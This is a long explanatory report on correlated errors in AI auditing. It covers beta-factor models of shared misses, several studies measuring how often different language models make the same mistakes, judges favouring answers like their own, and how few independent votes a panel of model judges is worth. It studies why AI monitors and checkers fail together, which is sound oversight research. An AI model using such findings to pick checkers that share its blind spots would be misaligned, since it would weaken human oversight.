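Two AI systems often share parts, such as the underlying model or the tool that retrieves their records. When several components fail at once for one shared reason, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure. They often summarise the risk with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a shared cause. Littlewood cites reported values between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware, but doubts that one constant is enough. As engineers improve each component, they may remove its separate faults faster than the shared ones, which would raise the beta factor.

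Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, apply the beta factor to AI auditors as part of a scheme for grading audits. In their model, a fault sometimes triggers a shared cause, and then every auditor with the shared parts misses it. Otherwise each auditor misses it independently. If s is the chance of a shared miss and q is each auditor's miss rate on the remaining faults, then for k auditors:

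chance that all miss = s + (1 − s) × q^k

Suppose each auditor misses 10 percent of faults, and half of those misses have a shared cause. Then every auditor misses the same 5 percent of faults, and each separately misses about 5.3 percent of the rest. One auditor lets through 10 percent of all faults, two let through about 5.3 percent, and three let through about 5.01 percent. Adding more auditors never brings the total below 5 percent, because they all miss those same faults. Two auditors with the same 10 percent miss rate but unrelated errors would let through 1 percent.

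Two checkers can miss the same error because of something they share outside the model, such as a tool. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe automated checks of web records in which 74 responses stopped at exactly the size limit of the program that read them. If an agent and its auditor both read a file through a tool that cuts it off, neither receives the end, even if one is a language model and the other a set of fixed rules. Suppose a shared model causes joint misses on 3 percent of faults and a shared tool causes them on another 2 percent. Together they cause joint misses on about 5 percent of faults, and replacing the model leaves the 2 percent caused by the tool.

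Nobody has measured the beta factor for AI auditors, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. They chose a value of 0.9 for an auditor from the same family as the system it audits, which would put the floor at 9 percent in this example. Their model gives a clear reason why adding copies of one auditor soon stops helping, but it is less informative about what happens when other models replace the copies.

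### What a change of model leaves in place

The common-cause model sets the error correlation between two auditors to zero if they share no parts. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives no reason to expect this, because auditors that share no parts can still miss the same faults when those faults are hard for both to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this objection and describe the zero as an assumption. They argue that AI systems are still more prone to correlated errors than the programs students wrote in 1986, because developers build AI systems on shared foundations, whereas the students' mistakes only happened to coincide. This argument is good when applied to two copies of one model, but for models from separate developers, its strength depends on how much of the correlation comes from shared parts.

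Gorbett and colleagues suspect that changing family barely helped in their measurements because errors cluster on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions. They did not test this explanation, but in the invented example of 1,000 claims, it could account for a correlation about as large as the 0.26 they found between families. A firm that replaced a checker from the producer's family with an equally accurate outside one might then see joint misses fall from 4.2 to only 3.3 percent, rather than to the 1 percent it had hoped for.

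The objection is also somewhat hopeful, because each auditor may still catch a hard fault, whereas a shared cause makes all of them miss it. The next table compares three groups of auditors in which each auditor misses 10 percent of faults. In the last column the auditors have no shared parts, but 19 percent of faults are hard, and each auditor misses about 53 percent of the hard faults and none of the easy ones. The numbers were chosen so that two auditors do equally well in the last two columns.

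| Auditors | Unrelated errors | Half of misses from shared causes | Some faults hard, no shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 5.0% | 0.03% |

Two auditors have an error correlation of 0.47 in both of the last two columns, so a researcher who studied only pairs could not tell the two situations apart. The results differ with three auditors, and the difference is very large with ten. Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same point about their own floor. Data on pairs give only an upper limit for it, and the true value could be anywhere from that limit down to zero. Finding the true value requires groups of at least three auditors and faults that someone has confirmed independently.

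More auditors help in the last column because each has a fair chance of catching even a hard fault. But in the mailing-list example, if every model takes "inactive" to mean no recent purchase, no auditor will catch the mistake, however many are added. This is true whether the misreading comes from shared training text or from an instruction that almost anyone would read that way.

Keeping checkers apart can even make errors in the requirements harder to correct. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written versions of the software for its 777 airliner because separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against such errors.

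## How often different models make the same mistake

A firm that adds a second model as a checker needs to know how often the two models go wrong together. Researchers can measure this on any test with an answer key, and have done so for several hundred models. They find that errors overlap substantially on most tests, including between models from competing companies. They agree less about why the errors overlap and how much a firm gains by getting its checker from a different developer.

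### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, and it uses existing answers from two public leaderboards. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, it counts how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

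Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options. When two models both answered one of these questions incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 42 percent of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 13 percent. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60 percent, against 33 percent for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm exceeded the chance rate.

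Some of this overlap is easy to explain. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which was probably built on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the Helm questions that both missed. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22 percent of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A firm that used one to check the other would have had almost no independent check, even though the models came from different suppliers.

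The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the shared error, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong by a similar amount. The overlap still had a practical effect in a simulated job market where 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may simply have been poor candidates.

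### Three measures for one pair of models

Studies of shared errors report several different numbers, and they are not interchangeable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

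CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A model gives each answer option a probability. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. If one model gives option A 80 percent and option B 20 percent, and the other gives them 60 and 40 percent, their agreement on that question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

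Chance agreement depends on how good the models are, because two accurate models often agree simply by being right. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (k − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and each puts all its probability on one option on each question. Both are right on 62 questions and both are wrong on 22. They choose the same wrong option on 14 of those 22, so they agree on 76 questions in total. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 ÷ 3, or 0.52, so CAPA is 0.24 ÷ 0.48, or 0.50. The table shows CAPA and the other measures for this example, and what each would be if the two models never chose the same wrong option.

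| Measure | 14 of 22 joint mistakes match | None match | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 64% | 0% | 33% |
| CAPA | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Error correlation | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |

Error correlation doesn't account for which wrong answer each model gave. A checker that would have made a different mistake may still detect that the producer's answer is wrong, so on open-ended questions this measure can underestimate how well the checker would catch the producer's errors.

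### Are better models more alike?

Kim and colleagues used regression, which estimates the separate contribution of several factors, to find what predicts matching mistakes. When two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If the models came from the same company, the estimate rose by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. The estimate was about 74 percent if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52 percent if both were one standard deviation less accurate.

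On Hugging Face, by contrast, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture another 7.6, while an equally large rise in both models' accuracy added only 5. Hugging Face lists many open models adapted from the same few originals, so a shared origin may matter more there than among Helm's commercial models.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar within the more capable groups. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so the researchers doubted that difficulty explained the trend.

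Part of the trend could still come from the tests. Accurate models no longer make the simple mistakes that would differ from model to model, and the questions they still miss may each have one especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two good models would both give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

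More recent work doesn't show that models are simply becoming more alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated from what 62 tasks called for. The deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models released between 2024 and 2026 using 25 measures of their text. Individual models became more repetitive, but they did not become more like one another overall. Their wording and detailed content became less similar, while the general meaning of their answers became more similar. The study did not measure errors, but its findings are a reason not to judge a checker's independence by its style, since two models may word the same mistaken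 answer quite differently.

### Judges and answers like their own

Shared mistakes distort scores when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues tested this by replacing the Helm answer key with one model's answers. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 15, the judge gives the weaker model a score of 64 (55 + 9) instead of 60. If they matched on only 5 of the 15, the chance rate of one in three, the score would be 60.

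When the weaker model is the judge, it also gives the stronger one 64, although the true score is 80, because it marks down every correct answer that it doesn't know. Kim and colleagues found both effects on the leaderboard, where each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Judges also often scored models from their own company especially generously.

Goel and colleagues tested judges that read an answer, as judges do in practice, instead of comparing it with one of their own. They had 39 models answer 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong from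 their own knowledge.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like theirs. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41. Accurate models also tend to resemble good judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was weakest for some of the largest ones.

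Shared errors alone produce the same pattern in the Helm example, so it need not be favouritism. *Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to isolating how a judge treats its own mistakes. Its experiments used questions about medical images and hid which model had written each answer. The analysis covered only wrong answers and adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how easily each producer's errors got past checkers in general. Every checker was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models. The checkers could still have recognised their own style, but a simpler explanation is that a model that has misread a scan once will probably misread it again.

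This is compatible with Roytburg and colleagues' finding that most apparent self-preference is due to uncertainty. An unsure judge may pass any model's bad answer, and may be a little more likely to pass one it would have written itself.

### What changing the developer buys

If models from one family share more errors than models from different families, a firm could get a better check by changing supplier. Gorbett and colleagues, whose error correlations were used earlier to calculate joint misses, studied 15 open models from five families. The models had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The study used five sets of claims with known answers, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

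The researchers calculated their correlations from activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads, rather than from what the models wrote. They trained two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that use these numbers to predict whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups.

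| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With the logistic probe, pairs of models from different families had less correlated errors but slightly more false agreement than pairs from the same family. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4 percent for both same-family and cross-family pairs. With the mass-mean probe, it was still about one percentage point lower for cross-family pairs, but that difference was no longer detectable among models of similar size.

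The rate of false agreement varied far more than this between individual pairs of models, from 0.5 to 29 percent. A firm would therefore learn more by testing the two models it plans to use than by checking who made them.

Reading the models' activations produced fewer shared errors than reading their answers. After the researchers adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same share of claims, false agreement was 13.3 percent for the answers and 9.1 percent for the mass-mean probes. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, which reduced the overlap expected by chance from 9.3 to 5.4 percent. The extra overlap from correlation barely changed, falling from 4.0 to 3.7 percent. Unlike the answers, the probes were trained on labelled examples, an advantage that a firm without labels wouldn't have.

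The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that offered it. Newer models, used as people normally use them, may behave differently. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers in June 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of four mostly easy benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On harder questions from MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

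If two models are each wrong 10 percent of the time, these correlations imply that choosing the second model from a different family would cut joint misses from 5.8 to 5.1 percent on the first set and from 4.6 to 4.4 percent on the second. The gain was also small in the tests of open models. The higher correlations on the easy mix may partly reflect the mixing, since Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts more overlap in errors when a test combines questions of very different difficulty.

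Other recent measurements vary widely, partly because they use different tasks and scoring. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) reanalysed how seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 555 multiple-choice questions, and found an average error correlation of 0.285. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were later known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

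| Study | Models | Task | Error correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open models | True-or-false claims | 0.26 or 0.35 across families |
| Nee and colleagues | 7 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Multiple choice | 0.285 on average |
| Chen | 15 models in use in mid-2026 | Mixed benchmarks; MMLU-Pro | 0.46; 0.38 across families |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | Forecasts | 0.74 to 0.82 |

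The high correlations in the forecasting figures can't be compared directly with the other figures. A forecast's error is the probability it gave minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who both said 60 percent every time would have a correlation of 1 because their errors would be identical, even if 60 percent was the best possible forecast each time. High correlations are therefore normal among sensible forecasters, and only part of the overlap is likely to come from a shared blind spot.

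### Where shared errors come from

The cause of a shared mistake determines what a firm can do about it. A firm can switch suppliers or rewrite its instructions, but it can't change the internet data that the industry trains on.

The usual explanation for shared errors is shared training text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that when models from four competing companies described features of the world's writing systems, all four erred in the same direction on the same features. Their errors were correlated almost as strongly as the noise in the data allowed. The companies use different designs and training methods, so the study attributes the pattern to the text their models share. This inference is reasonable, but the study didn't test it by training models on different text, and any other influence common to the four companies would also fit the data.

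A better way to separate causes is to change one stage of training and see what happens. Developers train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example instructions and answers. They usually train it further towards responses that people prefer or that pass automatic tests. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests after each of the later stages. After the instruction stage, a single model's responses to the same request were already close to paraphrases of each other. Preference training and training to pass tests made them only modestly more similar.

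The researchers then asked for metaphors to find out where the sameness came from. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 980 examples, 30 of which were metaphors on topics they didn't plan to test. The model still had a favourite image for most of the test topics, such as a river for time. Adding one example that used a topic's favourite image strengthened the preference, and the image then appeared in 48 to 92 percent of samples. When the added example compared time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. It took five to seven copies of that example for the model to learn the sandwich comparison.

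Fortier and colleagues conclude that the preferences are already present in the base model and that instruction training brings them out. Base models also converged when the researchers gave them suitable prompts. This supports the idea that training text matters, though a phrase's frequency in that text did not by itself predict which image a model would favour. The experiments examined repetition by single models, not errors shared between different companies' models, so they are indirect evidence about checkers. They do suggest that fixing preference training alone wouldn't remove the problem.

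Later training may still play some part. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in instruction-tuned models than in base models. They also found the trend in Mamba, which has a different architecture from most language models, so changing the architecture might not help much. This counts against the view of Catalini and colleagues that shared architecture is the main source of common blind spots.

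Distillation is a more direct way for one company's habits to reach another's models. It means training a model on the output of a different one, usually a stronger one. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of distillation in 18 models that used tools to handle customer requests. Every model must call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, so agreement on that step isn't evidence of distillation. Some models also look up the booking first, which is optional. The researchers measured how often each model made the same optional choices as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

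With extended reasoning, Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Sonnet on 82.6 percent of these optional choices. Without it, Kimi-K2 matched on only 70.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.1, which has the same developer as Sonnet, matched on 81.0 percent, and GPT-5 on 71.3 percent. In a separate test, the researchers distilled a model and found that its tool habits moved towards its teacher's and away from those of another model. This is good evidence that distillation can transmit habits, but it doesn't establish where Kimi-K2 got its own.

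A student model could pick up its teacher's errors in the same way as the habits Yang and colleagues measured, which were not necessarily mistakes. Using several teachers may not prevent this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and warned that developers who distil from several of these models may get less variety than they expect.

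Shared benchmarks could also make models more alike, since developers who compete on the same tests have reason to make similar choices. The evidence for this is thin, and some of it concerns the format of the tests instead. On multiple-choice tests, a model that has to guess may favour a particular letter, and two models that favour C will share wrong answers without sharing any belief. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested this on 24 models by rotating the answer options. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern in the errors followed the letters rather than the content, but most of that pattern vanished when one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, was excluded. Letter preference is therefore a poor explanation for the overlap in errors among strong models.

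Ali also found that one model's errors on different questions clustered when every question came with the same worked examples, but not when the answers were drawn independently. A prompt can therefore be a shared cause of error. A firm that gives its producer and checker the same examples may be increasing the overlap in their errors, but the examples are much easier to change than the training text.

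### Is an outside checker better than a second look?

The family comparisons suggest that changing developer gains little. A study of checkers at work seems to contradict them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check each other's solutions, using 37 models in all. They measured how much a checker would improve the producer's results if the producer kept trying until the checker accepted an answer:

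verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − producer's accuracy

Suppose a producer gets 60 of 100 answers right. A checker that accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones passes 54 right and 16 wrong. About 77 percent of what it accepts is right, a gain of 17 points. If it accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers instead, the gain would be only 6 points.

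Checkers from a different family produced the largest gains, and models checking their own work produced the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family more often, and those from other families slightly less often. Across pairs of different models, a checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. Training two generations of Qwen models for step-by-step reasoning made them worse at filtering their own answers and better at filtering other families' answers.

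This can be true even if families differ little in how often their errors coincide. Gorbett and colleagues had every model judge the same fixed claims, and Chen compared answers that models gave separately. But Lu and colleagues showed the checker another model's solution. A model that reads its own faulty solution may follow the same steps to the same mistake, and Gorbett and colleagues expect more overlap in such cases. The largest benefit may therefore come from using a checker that didn't produce the solution, and choosing one from a different family may add less.

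Another, less worrying explanation for the poor results of self-checking is that some models already check their work as they write. By counting phrases such as "let me check", Lu and colleagues estimated that Qwen3 models did so in 96 percent of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73 percent, compared with 1 or 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If the first check was thorough, a second has fewer errors to find, and those that remain are ones the model has already failed to catch.

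Checkers helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where answers are often easy to verify, and least with factual recall. All of these were open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

Results for larger commercial models are more mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 look for errors in solutions to very hard mathematics problems, including their own solutions. Gemini and GPT-5 were both worst at spotting errors in Gemini's work, which the theory of shared errors would predict for Gemini but not for GPT-5. All three found it easier to spot errors by Claude, the weakest of them, and Claude could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. The strength of the model that wrote a solution seems to have mattered at least as much as whether that model was also checking it.

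Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested newer models on a task closer to ordinary review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and five errors were planted in each. GPT-5.4, two Gemini 2.5 models and a fresh session of Claude then reviewed them. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, GPT-5.4 got 32.3 percent and Claude 28.6 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, got 24.0 percent when it had the original request to work from.

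The reviewers found partly different errors. In one round, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 57 percent. Two reviews by Claude found 64, or 43 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model.

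Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 errors in that round, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were unrelated. The error correlation was 0.31, in the same range as many of the figures for older models. This result needs some caution because an automatic program matched the reviewers' comments to a Korean answer key, and many of Claude's reviews were in English, so Claude may have found more errors than it was credited with. The mixed pair's 57 percent was also the highest result among the combinations Song tried, and the lowest was 45 percent.

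Outside reviewers also made their own mistakes. Song attributed about 9 percent of their false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were complaints that a feature or tool familiar to Claude did not exist. On code, Claude's reviews of its own work scored higher than GPT-5.4's (40.7 percent against 37.2), mainly because Claude raised fewer false alarms. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored higher (42.1 percent against 24.5).

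A firm with only one good model can still benefit from a second check, provided the checker does something the producer didn't. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes several ways to do this with the same model in both roles. The checker can compare several attempts at a task and investigate where they differ. It can also focus on one claim at a time, follow a list of checks written by people, or look up a source the producer never opened.

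## How many independent opinions a panel of models gives

A firm that doubts a single AI judge can ask several the same question and follow the majority. The case for this goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a question has two possible answers, each voter has the same chance of being right, and the voters' mistakes are independent. If that chance is above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as it grows. When each voter is right 68 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 76 percent of the time, a majority of nine 87 percent, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9 percent. If the chance is below one half, a larger jury is less likely to be right. Nine voters who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority only 27 percent of the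 time.

The theorem depends heavily on independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". They prove a weaker theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, other jury theorems imply that the best group size is limited and possibly small. Language models' errors overlap even between companies, so it is more useful to ask how much each extra judge adds.

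### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as a given panel of correlated ones. Averaging n independent judges divides the variance of their error by n. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n of what it was for one judge. Independent judges would need this many votes to do equally well:

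effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent opinions. Adding more judges at that correlation never raises the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or 2.56.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | 21 judges | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 4.20 | 5.00 |
| 0.391 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.38 | 2.56 |
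| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The two bottom rows are typical of a panel made up of one model asked several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between a model's repeated votes on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges. They were 0.944 to 0.972 for a Qwen3 model and 0.664 to 0.706 for a MiniMax model.

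*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes the average of standardised errors, and that it applies to raw errors only if they vary equally from judge to judge. The formula also doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote. Two independent judges of equal skill are no more accurate voting together than one alone, since they either agree or tie, but a larger panel with the same two effective votes can be considerably more accurate than one judge.

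### Nine judges and 100 human labels

The figure of 2.18 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main questions came from three public sets in which every item has labels from 100 people. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each set, a third of them from the items that divided people most, and treated the most common human label as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses and is scored against a fixed answer key.

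| Question set | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Prediction if judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, and by a margin small enough to be due to chance. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have made the panel more accurate on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

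The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates but votes independently. The simulation allows for higher error rates on items that divided the human labellers, but this explained only 6.8 percent of the shortfall on MNLI. Kohli concludes that difficulty plays a small part. However, the simulation sorts items into three broad difficulty bands, and the share explained roughly doubled with ten bands. It also measures difficulty by human disagreement, and an item can be easy for people but hard for every model. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation is that separate voters fail together on items that are hard for those voters, so it could account for more of the overlap than these figures suggest.

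All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 290 of those labels (90.9 percent) were correct. Independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02 percent of unanimous verdicts, instead of 9.1 percent. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was right on 63.1 percent of the items where the judges disagreed.

Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. It scored 70.7 percent on MNLI, worse than a plain majority, probably because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy even when judges share the same error. Weighting judges by their accuracy on other items scored 72.2 percent. Across the four sets, neither method closed more than 11 percent of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between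 judges raised accuracy by 1.4 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

Kohli infers that no weighting scheme can extract another independent view from such a panel. Weighting can still improve accuracy, though. On SNLI, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the weight would have closed almost half the gap. Ordinary accuracy weights don't achieve this because they give a judge that is right 84 percent of the time only slightly more weight than one that is right 75 percent of the time.

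It is hard to know which judge to trust. Claude was the best judge on SNLI, but on MNLI it scored 68.3 percent, 3.7 points below the panel. The average judge scored 67.5 percent. A panel therefore gives some protection against choosing a bad judge. Kohli notes that the earlier work in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, not the best one.

Human labels appeared more independent. Ten labels drawn at random for each item were worth 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, which implies error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. But the labels were drawn without regard to who gave them, so these figures can't show mistakes that a particular team of people would share.

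The human majority is also a doubtful ground truth when an item is ambiguous. If 45 people say "neutral", 40 say "contradiction" and 15 say "entailment", nine judges that all answer "contradiction" count as nine shared errors. Every judge was wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, and on 22 of those, fewer than half the annotators had chosen the winning label. On average, 35 percent of people had given the panel's "wrong" answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and the figure for RewardBench was the lowest of all.

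### Panels that gain from voting

A study at Amazon found a similar number of effective votes but a better outcome. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, checked labels for 12,726 product descriptions in Spanish, French, Italian and German. A judge decided whether each description supported, contradicted or left open a stated attribute, such as the colour silver. The researchers gave each of seven models three differently worded prompts, for a total of 21 judge configurations.

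The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The full panel still scored 95.2 percent, compared with 92.1 percent for the best single configuration and 88.0 percent for the average one. Adding models helped more than adding prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8 percent, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9 percent. The error correlation was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models.

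However, the comparison is biased in the panel's favour. When the majority agreed with the data generator's label, as happened for 89 percent of the items, the researchers accepted that label without review. On those items the panel was always scored as correct, and any judge that disagreed with it was scored as wrong. An expert who audited 400 of the accepted labels overturned 12, all in cases that had split the judges. Weighted by how common such cases are, this implies that the panel was wrong but scored as correct on about 2.1 percent of the whole set, which lowers its accuracy to around 93 percent. To match the panel, the best single judge would have to be right on somewhere between half and three quarters of those items. The panel's lead is probably real, but smaller than three points.

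Unanimous verdicts were also more reliable than in Kohli's test. The expert overturned none of 100, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3 percent. The answer to an Amazon question is usually in the product text, so models are less likely to share a misreading than when they judge what one sentence implies.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied panels that give scores instead of votes. Its 13 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, rated responses for qualities such as helpfulness. The average correlation between judges' scores was 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on a third. Those figures overstate shared error, because two good judges will both score a good response highly. A closer measure is whether each judge's scores fell within a set distance of the reference scores. The correlation on that measure was 0.45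 to 0.53, which makes three judges worth about 1.5 independent votes. In practice, the panel's error fell sharply between one judge and three, and a fourth made little further difference.

Acharya and colleagues also replaced the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. This protects against one judge failing badly when the others don't. For example, one small model returned unreadable output on 33 percent of the prompts in one benchmark, and the software recorded each failure as a row of zeros. When they replaced 30 percent of scores with random extremes, three small judges had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. The largest single model, with 18 times as many parameters as the three together, had an error of 1.55 under the same conditions. With no corruption, the geometric median was at most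 6.4 percent worse than the average. It offers no protection when every judge makes the same mistake, because the scores then cluster around the wrong value.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

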